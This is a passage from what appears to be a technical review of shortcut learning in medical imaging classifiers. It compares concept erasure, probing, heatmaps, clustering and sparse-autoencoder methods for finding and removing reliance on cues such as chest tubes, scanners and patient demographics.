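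Muhumuza and Kalenzi propose a different experiment, comparing networks fine-tuned on X-rays with and without annotations. This would test whether networks learn the shortcut from annotated training data, but it would not explain why the ablations had no effect on the existing classifiers. Muhumuza and Kalenzi also claim that mechanistic auditing finds what behavioural testing cannot, but they never ran the most direct behavioural test, which is to remove the text and see whether the diagnosis changes. DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar test by swapping the markers between COVID-19 X-rays, and the predictions changed greatly.

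### Erasing a concept from the embedding

When a sign is spread over many components, researchers can try to erase it from the whole embedding. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess exactly when images with and without the concept have the same average embedding. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes these averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula simplifies to

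r(e) = e − d × [d · Σ⁻¹(e − μ)] ÷ [d · Σ⁻¹d]

Here d is the difference between the two average embeddings, μ is the overall average, and the matrix Σ describes how the embeddings vary. The two bracketed terms give a number for how far an image lies towards the concept, and LEACE subtracts that multiple of d. Belrose and colleagues apply the formula at every layer in turn to erase a concept throughout a deep network.

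The resulting drop in AUROC does not reliably measure how much the classifier relies on the concept. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when a concept is associated with the diagnosis, LEACE must either remove the diagnostic signal that a linear classifier can use or leave traces of the concept among patients with the same diagnosis. They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, where 88% of patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of patients without a tube.

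Suppose a linear classifier ignores tubes completely and gives a score of 1 to every collapsed lung and 0 to everyone else. The average score is then 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for those without. LEACE forces these averages to be equal. If it does so by lowering the score of every patient with a tube by the same amount, the result is:

| Patient | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
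| Collapsed lung, tube | 1 | 0.23 |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 1 | 1 |
| No collapsed lung, tube | 0 | −0.77 |
| No collapsed lung, no tube | 0 | 0 |

A patient with a tube and a collapsed lung is now much harder to distinguish from a patient with neither. In a real classifier, where scores vary within each group, AUROC would fall even though the classifier never used the tube. The scores still reveal the tube within each diagnosis, because patients with a tube always score 0.77 lower than those without. After applying LEACE to the embeddings of three foundation models, He and colleagues likewise found that chest tubes remained detectable within each diagnosis.

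Their alternative removes only the differences between patients with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis. It recovered most of the diagnostic performance that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE. They designed it for privacy, but it also suits tests of reliance, because it would leave the scores in this example unchanged.

### Scanners and hospitals

Erasure is unnecessary if the component of interest feeds straight into the final linear layer, because that layer's weights show how it uses the embedding. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) uses this to test whether classifiers of fetal ultrasound images rely on information about the scanner. A probe on the embeddings of a network trained to recognise body parts identified the scanner with an AUROC of 0.914, but the probe's weights were nearly at right angles to the classifier's. When the researchers trained the network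 on data where most images of each body part came from one scanner, the two sets of weights became more aligned, so the test can detect at least a strong shortcut.

A classifier can still rely on the scanner when its weights are at right angles to the probe's. The probe's weights point in the direction that best separates the scanners, but changing the scanner can move the embedding in a different direction. Suppose switching scanners adds (1, 0.5) to a two-number embedding, and the two numbers have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 among images from the same scanner. The best probe then uses only the first number. A classifier whose score is the second number has weights at right angles to the probe's, yet its score changes by 0.5 when the scanner changes.

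Vigneshwaran and colleagues instead estimated what their classifier's embeddings would have been without the influence of a given attribute. The classifier detects Parkinson's disease from brain MRI scans, and the data came from 426 patients and 409 healthy people at nine sites. An earlier study, *Identifying Biases in a Multicenter MRI Database for Parkinson's Disease Classification*, had retrained the last layer of a Parkinson's classifier to predict attributes such as sex, which tests whether the classifier encodes an attribute but not whether it relies on it. Vigneshwaran's team trained a causal generative model of how attributes such as site and sex influence the activations, and used it to remove one attribute at a time from the layer before the output.

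Removing site information lowered the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65, a loss of more than a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Removing sex information changed it by only 0.004, a useful control which shows that the editing procedure does not damage the classifier by itself. The size of the site effect is less certain. If patients at some sites had more advanced disease, the generative model could have removed real evidence of Parkinson's along with the signs of the site. Even so, this is stronger evidence of reliance than Muhumuza and Kalenzi have for corner text, because the intervention changed the classifier's performance.

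### Race, sex and age

In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes later studies by other groups. One group found that race can be identified from the distribution of brightness values alone, without anatomical information. Another found that diagnostic networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on photographs, which suggests that learning to diagnose added little racial information.

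Sutariya and Petersen tested whether preparing the images differently reduces how much networks encode race. They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, and tested them on both that collection and CheXpert. One method hid everything except the lungs and a margin around them, another cropped the image to a rectangle around the lungs, and a third, called CLAHE, evened out local contrast. The table gives AUROCs.

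| Preparation | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Diagnosis, MIMIC-CXR | Diagnosis, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

They conclude that cropping can reduce racial shortcut learning without making diagnoses less accurate. But the race columns measure encoding, and cropping did not reduce it on MIMIC-CXR. They used CheXpert only for testing, so the figure may be lower there because the race probe transfers less well to another hospital's cropped images, not because the images contain less information about race.

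In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured encoding and reliance separately in 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For each of 24 patient attributes, they subtracted the part of the embedding that the attribute predicts linearly, retrained a linear classifier, and recorded the drop in AUROC. They averaged this drop over ten findings and six foundation models.

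| Attribute | AUROC for predicting the attribute | Drop in diagnostic AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The strength of an attribute's association with a finding explained 50.6% of the variation in these drops. The proof by He and colleagues suggests that this is because removing an attribute associated with the diagnosis can reduce accuracy even if the classifier never used it. Heart failure also causes signs that a classifier should use, such as an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. The tiny drops for sex and race are therefore more informative than the larger one for heart failure. They show that a retrained linear classifier can do almost as well without the linear signal for either attribute, although the original classifier could have used that signal. A nonlinear probe could still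 recover sex and race after the subtraction, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91, so the result may not hold for networks with more layers after the embedding.

A classifier can also treat groups differently with little effect on AUROC. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared race groups in 117 chest X-ray classifiers, each with a single decision threshold for all patients. In MIMIC-CXR, no classifier had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between race groups, but 107 had a significant difference in false positive rate. In the typical classifier, the groups with the highest and lowest rates differed by 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. In CheXpert, 54 classifiers had a significant difference in false positive rate, and the typical gap was 6 per 100. Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed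 findings.

This pattern appears when one group's scores are higher overall. If a classifier adds 0.1 to the score of everyone in a group, their order and the group's AUROC stay the same, but more of them cross the threshold. A classifier that detects a patient's race and shifts the score accordingly would have this effect, but so would one that doesn't use race if the groups differ in age or severity of disease. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar ages whose X-rays were taken from the same direction, the average difference in false positives within hospitals was still significant in 88 classifiers.

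The differences were just as large when the image encoder had random weights, so they don't depend on anything the encoder learned about race. But a classifier built on random features can still respond to brightness, which is enough to identify race. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the threshold before retraining a model. This is sensible whether or not the classifier uses race, though they did not test new thresholds.

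Kim and colleagues found an average AUROC gap of 0.069 between the best and worst race groups in MIMIC-CXR, and removing race from the embeddings hardly changed it. A gap between best and worst cannot be negative, so sampling variation alone makes it positive. In Lotfinia and colleagues' classifiers for the same hospital, the typical gap was 0.060, and chance alone would produce about 0.046. Much of the gap Kim and colleagues found may therefore be noise.

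Age gave a different result. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used LEACE to erase age, sex and race together from the embeddings of CheXpert images, then trained small nonlinear classifiers on the erased embeddings. Askari and Golnari measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is the share of patients with disease whom a classifier calls healthy. With BiomedCLIP embeddings, this rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group before erasure, and 5.4 points higher after it. With RAD-DINO embeddings, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Diagnostic AUROC fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO.

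The smaller gap does not prove that the original classifiers relied on age. They may have used youth as evidence of health, which would improve average accuracy because younger patients are less likely to have most of these diseases, but would also lead to more missed disease in young patients. However, LEACE also equalises the average embeddings of the age groups, which would tend to raise young patients' disease scores even if the classifiers had used only signs of disease. Erasing age also did not narrow every gap. With BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for patients aged 80 or over went from 2.7 points below that of the largest group to 3.5 points above it. A better test of whether the classifiers used age would be to erase it only among patients with the same diagnosis, as He and colleagues did for chest tubes.

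## Can looking inside reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

Researchers who already suspect that a classifier relies on a particular cue can test for it directly. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, studied a collection of skin images in which 46% of the benign lesions, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured calibration patch. When they pasted patches into images of malignant lesions, the classifier mistook significantly more of them for benign. Earlier studies had found that skin classifiers rely on these patches, so the experiment confirmed a suspected shortcut and measured the harm it caused.

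Finding a cue that nobody suspects is harder than testing a suspected one, because nobody knows what to add to the image or remove from it. The case for looking inside the classifier depends mostly on this task.

### Heatmaps of single images

Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, combines the channels of a network's last convolutional layer. Let s be the score for a diagnosis and Aₖ(i, j) the activation of channel k at position (i, j). Each channel gets a weight wₖ, which is the average slope of s with respect to that channel's activations. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

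heat(i, j) = max(0, w₁A₁(i, j) + w₂A₂(i, j) + …)

Suppose there are two channels with weights 2 and −1. Where their activations are 3 and 1, the weighted sum is 5, and the heatmap shows that value. Where they are 1 and 4, the sum is −2, and the heatmap shows nothing. In a ResNet-50, this layer has only 7 × 7 positions, so software stretches each value over a square of 32 × 32 pixels, which is about five centimetres wide on a typical chest X-ray. A drain and the edge of a collapsed lung can easily fall in the same square.

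In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the heatmaps. They also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM produced almost the same heatmaps whatever the weights were. These heatmaps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which an edge detector can do without any training.

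Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did plain gradients. But on one similarity measure, Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed about as little as those of the methods that failed. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites a later finding by Yona and Greenfeld that the random-weight test's outcome depends on the data, so the test should not be the only basis for comparing methods. Researchers still use it; *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to a new transformer design, whose heatmaps changed greatly when the weights were randomized.

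A heatmap that passes this test depends on the network, but a person might still be unable to find a shortcut with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They gave images in one class a cue (a hospital's text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) and trained networks on the result. They counted a network as relying on the cue only if adding it to images of other classes switched more than 85% of the network's answers to the cue's class.

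When the researchers knew the cue and could easily see it, they could use either heatmaps or TCAV to confirm that the network relied on it. Both methods were less effective for blur. On images without the cue, explanations did not reliably distinguish a network that relied on it from one that did not. Heatmaps could also make a network appear to rely on a cue that it ignored.

Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, then judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Depending on the condition, they saw heatmaps, TCAV results, the most influential training images or no explanation. None of the explanations helped people who hadn't been warned about possible cues. Among those who had been warned, only TCAV helped, and only when the cues were visible. The study provides no evidence that radiologists would do better with X-rays, though they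 might. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may detect unknown cues, and it proposes a way to compare explanations.

An unsuspected shortcut is hard to find with heatmaps, partly because they can highlight a hospital's tag only on X-rays that have one. If 2% of the X-rays have the tag, someone who checks 20 at random has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no tags.

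### Clustering thousands of heatmaps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) computes a heatmap for every image in a class and groups the heatmaps by pairwise similarity. A person then inspects the groups that look unusual. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) recall in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that SpRAy revealed a classifier was using photographers' watermarks to recognise horses.

The watermark was easy to find because it appeared in much the same place each time. If a skin classifier relies on a ruler at the left edge of one image and at the right edge of another, simplified four-cell heatmaps for the two images might be (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). These do not overlap, so their similarity is zero, even though the classifier relied on a ruler both times.

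A later version of SpRAy compares images by channel instead of by location. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides the score among the neurons of each layer. SpRAy then keeps one relevance value per channel. If a channel responds to rulers anywhere in the image, both skin images have a high value for that channel and end up in the same group. Pahde and colleagues analysed a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma. Images with rulers were scattered when compared by location but formed a cluster when compared by channel. They also grouped the channels themselves and found unusual ones that responded to rulers, white hair and a bluish tint.

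A shortcut can be too common to stand out as an outlier. Pahde and colleagues added static noise to half of the heart recordings (ECGs) that showed a thickened heart muscle. The noisy recordings formed a clear group, but the group was not an outlier. A related method called PCX solved this by describing the typical patterns of relevance within a diagnosis. One of these patterns was clearly the noise, and it covered half of the test recordings.

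PCX was less successful with a vision transformer trained on endoscopy images, which doctors take inside the gut with a camera on a flexible tube. The researchers had planted a timestamp in some of the images that showed disease. Adding the timestamp to every test image reduced the transformer's accuracy from 93% to 42%, so it relied heavily on this shortcut. Although the researchers knew about the shortcut, none of the patterns they found with PCX centred on the timestamp.

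### From a cluster to a corrected classifier

Finding a suspicious group is the first step of a procedure called Reveal2Revise. In the version that Pahde and colleagues extended, it works as follows:

1. Find distinctive groups of images or channels, and have a person decide whether each one reflects a shortcut or a valid sign of disease.
2. Fit a concept vector that separates the images with the cue from other images.
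3. Rank the remaining images by their reading along this vector. A person inspects the highest-ranked ones and corrects their labels, and the vector is fitted again.
4. Compute a heatmap for the reading along the vector, which marks where the cue lies in each image.
5. Change the classifier so that it stops using the cue.
6. Test it again on images with and without the cue.

Steps 3 and 4 could save much labelling. When ranking 28,878 chest X-rays for pacemakers, the best concept vectors reached an AUROC of 0.98 in VGG16 (an older convolutional network), 0.97 in ResNet-50 and 0.86 in the transformer. Some of the highest-ranked images contained pacemakers or rulers that earlier labelling had missed.

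To measure the correction, Pahde and colleagues used planted cues. They added a black circle, like the view through a microscope, to 20% of the melanomas, a timestamp to 10% of the endoscopy images with disease, and extra brightness to 10% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart. One method of correction, RR-ClArC, trains the classifier further with a penalty:

loss = error in the diagnosis + λ × (slope of the score along the concept vector)²

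The table shows accuracy before and after this correction when every test image contains the cue. The last column shows accuracy on ordinary test images after the correction.

| Network | Images | Cue added, before | Cue added, after | Ordinary images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Skin | 28% | 76% | 86% |
| ResNet-50 | Endoscopy | 62% | 96% | 97% |
| ResNet-50 | Chest X-rays | 44% | 79% | 82% |
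| Vision transformer | Skin | 27% | 31% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Endoscopy | 42% | 42% | 93% |
| Vision transformer | Chest X-rays | 25% | 31% | 80% |

The correction worked well in ResNet-50 and almost as well in VGG16, but it hardly helped the transformer, even though the transformer's slope along the concept vector fell to zero in all three cases. Anyone who checked only the slope would have thought the repair was complete. The transformer presumably still received information about the cue along other directions. Penalising its use of the marked area of the image worked better, raising accuracy on images with the cue to 59% for skin and 54% for endoscopy, still far below its accuracy on ordinary images.

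A quicker correction subtracts the cue's direction from the activations without further training. In VGG16, doing this for every skin image cut accuracy on ordinary images from 85% to 42%, probably because the direction also carried signs of disease. The correction worked much better on the ECGs. Before correction, the network wrongly reported thickened heart muscle in 43% of recordings from unaffected people after noise was added. Subtracting the direction reduced this to 2%, and the penalty reduced it to 9%, both with no loss of accuracy on clean recordings.

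### Searching for neurons by description

SemanticLens replaces the search for unusual groups with something closer to a text search. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, describe how it works. For each neuron, it collects the images that activate the neuron most, crops them to the relevant part and averages their embeddings from a second model, one trained on images with captions. That model can also embed a phrase such as "ruler", so the neuron gets a score for the phrase:

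match = similarity to the phrase − similarity to an empty phrase

The user supplies a list of valid signs and a list of known artefacts. Neurons that match neither list are left for a person to inspect, and these could reveal an unsuspected shortcut.

Looking inside a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs revealed shortcuts nobody had suspected. Among the neurons that mattered for recognising an ox, some unmatched ones responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which accompany oxen in the training photographs. Dreyer and colleagues then generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox. "Ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half of these pictures, so the inspection had found cues that affected the output.

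The medical example is less impressive as a discovery because earlier studies had already reported the artefacts in question. Dreyer and colleagues audited a VGG16 that detects melanoma, checking for hair, plasters, reddened skin, rulers, dark corners and skin markings. Using SemanticLens, they found neurons for several of these, including a measuring scale, a blue plaster and red skin. This is a fast way to check for known artefacts.

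Dreyer and colleagues also removed the 40 of 512 neurons in one layer that they had linked to artefacts. Accuracy for melanoma on images without artefacts rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. But the classifier remained very sensitive to the artefacts. Adding a red tint still lowered its accuracy on other lesions by more than 20%. Only retraining on images with artefacts pasted in at random made it much less sensitive.

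### Auditing a suspected attribute

Sometimes researchers suspect an attribute, such as the patient's sex, without knowing what in the image reveals it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a method called OSCAR for this situation. It compares three networks:

- the classifier under test
- a reference classifier for the same disease, trained on data in which the disease is about equally common in men and women
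- a network trained to predict sex

OSCAR divides each image into regions and ranks them by their average value in a heatmap, usually from Grad-CAM. Each region's median rank across all test images gives one overall ranking per network. The method then takes the rankings for the tested classifier and the sex network, subtracts whatever the reference classifier's ranking can predict from each, and correlates the remainders. A high correlation suggests that the tested classifier relies on the same regions as the sex network, beyond what the disease itself explains.

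Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR by creating a strong shortcut. They trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 9,950 showed either a woman with fluid or a man without it. OSCAR's correlation score was about 0.9 for ResNet-50 and 0.8 for a second convolutional network, and it fell towards zero as they balanced the training data. A probe for sex in ResNet-50 had nearly the same AUROC whether the training data were skewed (0.92) or balanced (0.91). OSCAR's score therefore tracked reliance on sex much better than the probe, which measured how well sex was encoded.

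The method's p-values are probably too small. Achara and colleagues calculated them by shuffling the regions, which treats the regions as independent. But ResNet-50's heatmap has only 49 cells, and they always divided the X-rays into more regions than that, so neighbouring regions often took their values from the same cells.

On X-rays, the regions behind the correlation were spread over most of the image, which gives a radiologist little to inspect. Reducing the influence of these regions helped little. Accuracy for the worst-performing combination of sex and diagnosis rose from 26% to 30% with ResNet-50 and fell from 35% to 33% with the other network. On photographs of faces, where the cues were more concentrated, the same method raised ResNet-50's accuracy for the worst-performing group from 21% to 75%.

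In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) consider no single detector reliable enough. Their software contains 20 detectors. They benchmarked the 13 that need only embeddings and labels, and reported how many raised an alarm. Three of the 13 always raised an alarm on artificial embeddings that contained no shortcut, so Cajas and colleagues recommend leaving these out. The table shows how much leaving them out changes the result. The ranges cover seven networks for CheXpert and four for MIMIC-CXR.

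| Attribute | CheXpert, of 13 | CheXpert, of 10 | MIMIC-CXR, of 13 | MIMIC-CXR, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 6–8 | 3–5 | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| Age | 6–7 | 3–4 | 5 | 2 |
| Race | 6–7 | 3–4 | 5 | 2 |

Even the lower counts may be too high. A fourth detector, based on frequencies, also raised constant false alarms when the artificial embeddings had 512 numbers, and at least one of the medical models uses 768. It was among the five detectors that raised alarms most often on the X-rays. If those five produced the result for race in MIMIC-CXR, only one detector without this problem supports that result.

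The linear probes could not detect race at all, and Cajas and colleagues suggest that networks encode race less linearly than sex. The sample size could also explain the result. Kim, Kim and colleagues did predict race from MIMIC-CXR embeddings, but they had about 150 times as many X-rays as Cajas and colleagues, who had about 1,500. They also compared only Black and White patients, whereas Cajas and colleagues compared White patients with everyone else.

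Like OSCAR, ShortKit-ML requires a label for every attribute it checks, so it cannot detect a cue that nobody has thought of. As Cajas and colleagues acknowledge, its alarms indicate that a model encodes an attribute, not that the model relies on it.

### How many of the finds were new?

Most of the cues these methods found in medical data were ones that researchers had planted, read about or chosen in advance.

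| Method | Planted or artificially strengthened | Already reported or chosen in advance | Possibly new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal2Revise | Black circle, timestamp, brightness, ECG noise | Rulers, plasters, skin markings, hair, red skin, pacemakers | Reflections, insertion tubes, bluish tint |
| SemanticLens | None | Rulers, plasters, red skin | None |
| OSCAR | Link between sex and disease | Sex | Regions linked to sex |
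| ShortKit-ML | Shifted numbers in artificial embeddings | Sex, age, race | None |

Pahde and colleagues do not present the three shortcuts that Reveal2Revise may have found as discoveries, and they measured the effect of correction only for the planted cues. The bluish tint is the most doubtful shortcut of the three. A blue-white veil is a real sign of melanoma, so a channel that responds to blue may respond partly to a valid sign.

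The explanation for the insertion tubes is more convincing. They appeared mainly in endoscopy images labelled as normal, some of which were taken with the endoscope bent back on itself so that its own tube is visible in the image. A classifier could learn to treat a visible tube as a sign of a healthy gut. A doctor shown the cluster would probably recognise the problem immediately, as intended in this kind of discovery. But someone who read the dataset's list of categories could have predicted the problem without looking inside the network.

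Work on individual components has found other possible shortcuts, including the background feature in Mammo-SAE and the attention head that attends to text in the corner of the image, but nobody has shown that either affects a diagnosis. Tang and colleagues' 900 patterns for devices and image artifacts are a richer source of candidates, but most have not been checked.

By comparison, a radiologist discovered a classifier's reliance on chest drains by reading through its mistakes, and Zech and colleagues noticed the emergency department's inverted X-rays by looking at the images. Neither discovery required access to the network's components. In published work, careful inspection of images and errors has a better record of finding unsuspected medical shortcuts than inspection of the network.

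That record is based on few attempts. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review of 173 papers by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, found that most machine-learning studies in the field neither test for shortcuts nor report them. Methods that search whole datasets are also newer than reading through a model's errors.

Human effort is even harder to compare. Reveal2Revise needs a person to judge the clusters, inspect the ranked images and decide what the classifier should unlearn, but Pahde and colleagues did not record how long this took. SemanticLens labels neurons automatically, but people still have to write the lists and examine whatever matches neither list. OSCAR and ShortKit-ML need little inspection once someone has labelled the attributes, though the labelling may be the larger job.

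In a fair comparison, the people searching for shortcuts would not know whether a classifier had one or what it was. One team would plant shortcuts in some clinical classifiers and leave others clean. Radiologists would then audit them for the same amount of time, half using clusters or SAE features and half using only the images and the classifier's mistakes. The team would then compare how many shortcuts each group found, how many false alarms it raised and how many hours each discovery took. Adebayo and colleagues' blinded study of dog breeds came close to this design, but it did not test clusters or SAE features, and its participants were not clinicians working on medical images.

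## Does removing a shortcut component repair the classifier?

If a classifier relies on a component that carries a shortcut, removing that component should correct the diagnosis on images where the shortcut is misleading, such as X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs. Repair is therefore a practical test of whether researchers have found the right component. It is also a stricter test than checking the network's internal numbers, which had made it look as though Reveal2Revise repaired the vision transformer when it had not.

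Researchers can intervene at three points, and each has its own weakness:

| Repair | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression at test time | The embedding of each new image | The classifier keeps weights that it learned with the shortcut present |
| Masking before training | The embeddings used to train a new final layer | The new layer can learn the same shortcut from the remaining features |
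| Penalty during training | The classifier's weights | The penalty may cover only part of the shortcut |

Suppose two features respond equally to chest drains and each has a weight of 1 in the classifier. Switching one off at test time halves the drain's effect on the score. If researchers instead train a new final layer without that feature, the other feature's weight can rise to 2, which restores the full effect.

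### Switching off tissue folds

The largest reported repair comes from PICASSO, the SAE-based system for tissue slides. Kim and colleagues used it to suppress folds, which form when a thin section of tissue creases on the slide. To find the fold features, they labelled 1,000 patches with folds and 1,000 without, then trained a sparse linear classifier on the SAE features. They amplified each feature this classifier used and checked whether the image generator produced more folds, which it did for five features. Folds were already a known shortcut with labelled examples, so the experiment tests repair but not discovery.

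Next, they trained a tumour classifier on data in which folds mostly accompanied normal tissue, and tested it on data in which folds accompanied tumours. Averaged over ten splits of the data, sensitivity was 0.990 on images with the original link and 0.612 on images with the reversed link. Setting the five features to zero at test time, without retraining, raised the 0.612 to 0.950.

These figures show that the classifier relied on folds and that the five features carry most of the signal. They do not show that the classifier was fully repaired, because Kim and colleagues report only sensitivity. A classifier trained on these data can also learn that the absence of a fold is a sign of cancer, and suppression makes every image look free of folds. Suppose the score is

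score = 0.5 + T − 2F

where T is 1 for tumour tissue, F is 1 for a fold, and a positive score means "tumour". This classifier makes no mistakes when only normal tissue has folds. With the link reversed, it gives these results:

| Image | Score before | Score with F switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour with a fold | −0.5 (missed) | 1.5 (found) |
| Normal tissue without a fold | 0.5 (false alarm) | 0.5 (false alarm) |

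Sensitivity rises from 0% to 100%, while specificity stays at 0%. The real classifier is unlikely to be this bad, but only its specificity on normal tissue without folds could show whether it is. Switching off five unrelated features would also have been a useful control.

### Masking features before training

In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) had people choose which features to remove from ProtoMIL, a system that classifies slides from SAE features. Only 74 of its 2,048 features were active on any of 7.7 million patches of lymph node and prostate tissue, so the researchers could examine all 74 with a pathologist. Five represented artifacts. Three of the ten features that contributed most to the prostate classifier had no diagnostic meaning and responded to blur or the edge of the tissue.

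Sun and colleagues set the unwanted features to zero and retrained the classifier. AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.913 for lymph nodes and from 0.970 to 0.964 for the prostate. The classifier evidently doesn't need these features, but the test slides came from the same collections as the training slides, so any shortcut would still work on them. They did not test slides on which blur or tissue edges were associated with the wrong label, or check whether blur could still be detected from the remaining features.

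Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, automated the choice of features and tested the result on tissue that had been through different scanners and preparation. The task was to predict from small cores of prostate cancer whether the disease would return within five years of surgery. The method has three steps:

1. Train an SAE with 3,840 features on embeddings of 8,141 cores, each scanned on two machines, A and B.
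2. Train a linear "domain classifier" to tell the two machines apart from the SAE features. Both sets of images show the same tissue, so only the scan can give the answer away. Rank the features by their weights, with those that point most strongly to scanner B at the top.
3. Set the top-ranked features to zero and train a relapse classifier on images from scanner A alone.

The table gives the AUROC for relapse, averaged over five runs. The baseline is a linear classifier trained on the original embeddings. The last four rows are domains absent from all training.

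| Images | Baseline | SAE, no mask | SAE, 256 masked | SAE, 3,500 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| Scanner B | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| Core from another part of the prostate | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| Thin sections | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Thick sections | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| Long staining | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |

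The average score across the four unseen domains rose from 0.6142 for the baseline to 0.6216 with 3,500 features masked. Scores on thin sections fell below the baseline because of the SAE, and masking recovered a little of that loss.

Witte and colleagues also masked random features as a control. They measured the effect with an index based on each image's 20 nearest neighbours in the embedding space. With two outcomes and two scanners, the index is

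(y − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 − (d − 0.5) ÷ 0.5

where y is the share of neighbours with the same outcome and d is the share from the same scanner. If 55% share the outcome and 80% share the scanner, the index is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. Masking by rank raised the index steadily, while masking random features hardly changed it until about 1,000 were gone. The ranking therefore did find features related to the scanner. But the control covers only this index, so it does not show whether 3,500 random features would have raised the AUROC just as much.

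### Why the gain was so small

The tissue-fold classifier relied on a strong shortcut, but the relapse classifier probably did not. The relapse classifier was trained on images from one scanner, so the scanner could not predict relapse in its training data. The baseline also did no worse on scanner B than on scanner A, so there was no drop in performance on scanner B to repair.

The unseen domains are also a poor match for the mask. The domain classifier had learned only the difference between scanners, but all four unseen domains used scanner A and differed in the tissue or its preparation. The largest gain was for the cores from another part of the prostate, which had the same section thickness, staining and scanner as the training images, so removing signs of the scanner or the preparation can hardly explain it. Without that domain, the average rises from 0.601 to 0.603.

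The mask that worked best on unseen domains also did not keep the features most neutral between scanners. It removed the 3,500 features that rank highest for scanner B, leaving the 340 whose weights point most strongly to scanner A. In a separate comparison on validation images, Witte and colleagues masked the 3,500 features with the largest weights in either direction, leaving the most neutral ones, and AUROC on scanner A fell from 0.715 to 0.688. The gain on unseen domains may simply come from training a classifier on fewer features, which reduces overfitting. It may also be slightly overstated, because 3,500 was the best of 13 mask sizes on those same domains.

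EXPOSE is therefore weak evidence against repair by masking, because it tested the method in a case with little sign of a shortcut. A section one micrometre thick may just contain less of the information that predicts relapse, and masking cannot restore missing information.

Researchers can also use matched scans to train against scanner differences without picking out features. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) did this with five foundation models in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*. Variation between scanners fell for each model, and the AUROC for predicting EGFR mutations rose. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) likewise recommends matched scans for improving foundation models after their initial training.

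### Chest drains and a labelling model

A penalty during training can help even when the shortcut predicts the diagnosis perfectly, so that the training labels can't separate the two. Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, created this situation in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Their training set had 576 chest X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a chest drain, and 576 with neither. The classifier was a linear layer on the embeddings of RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays.

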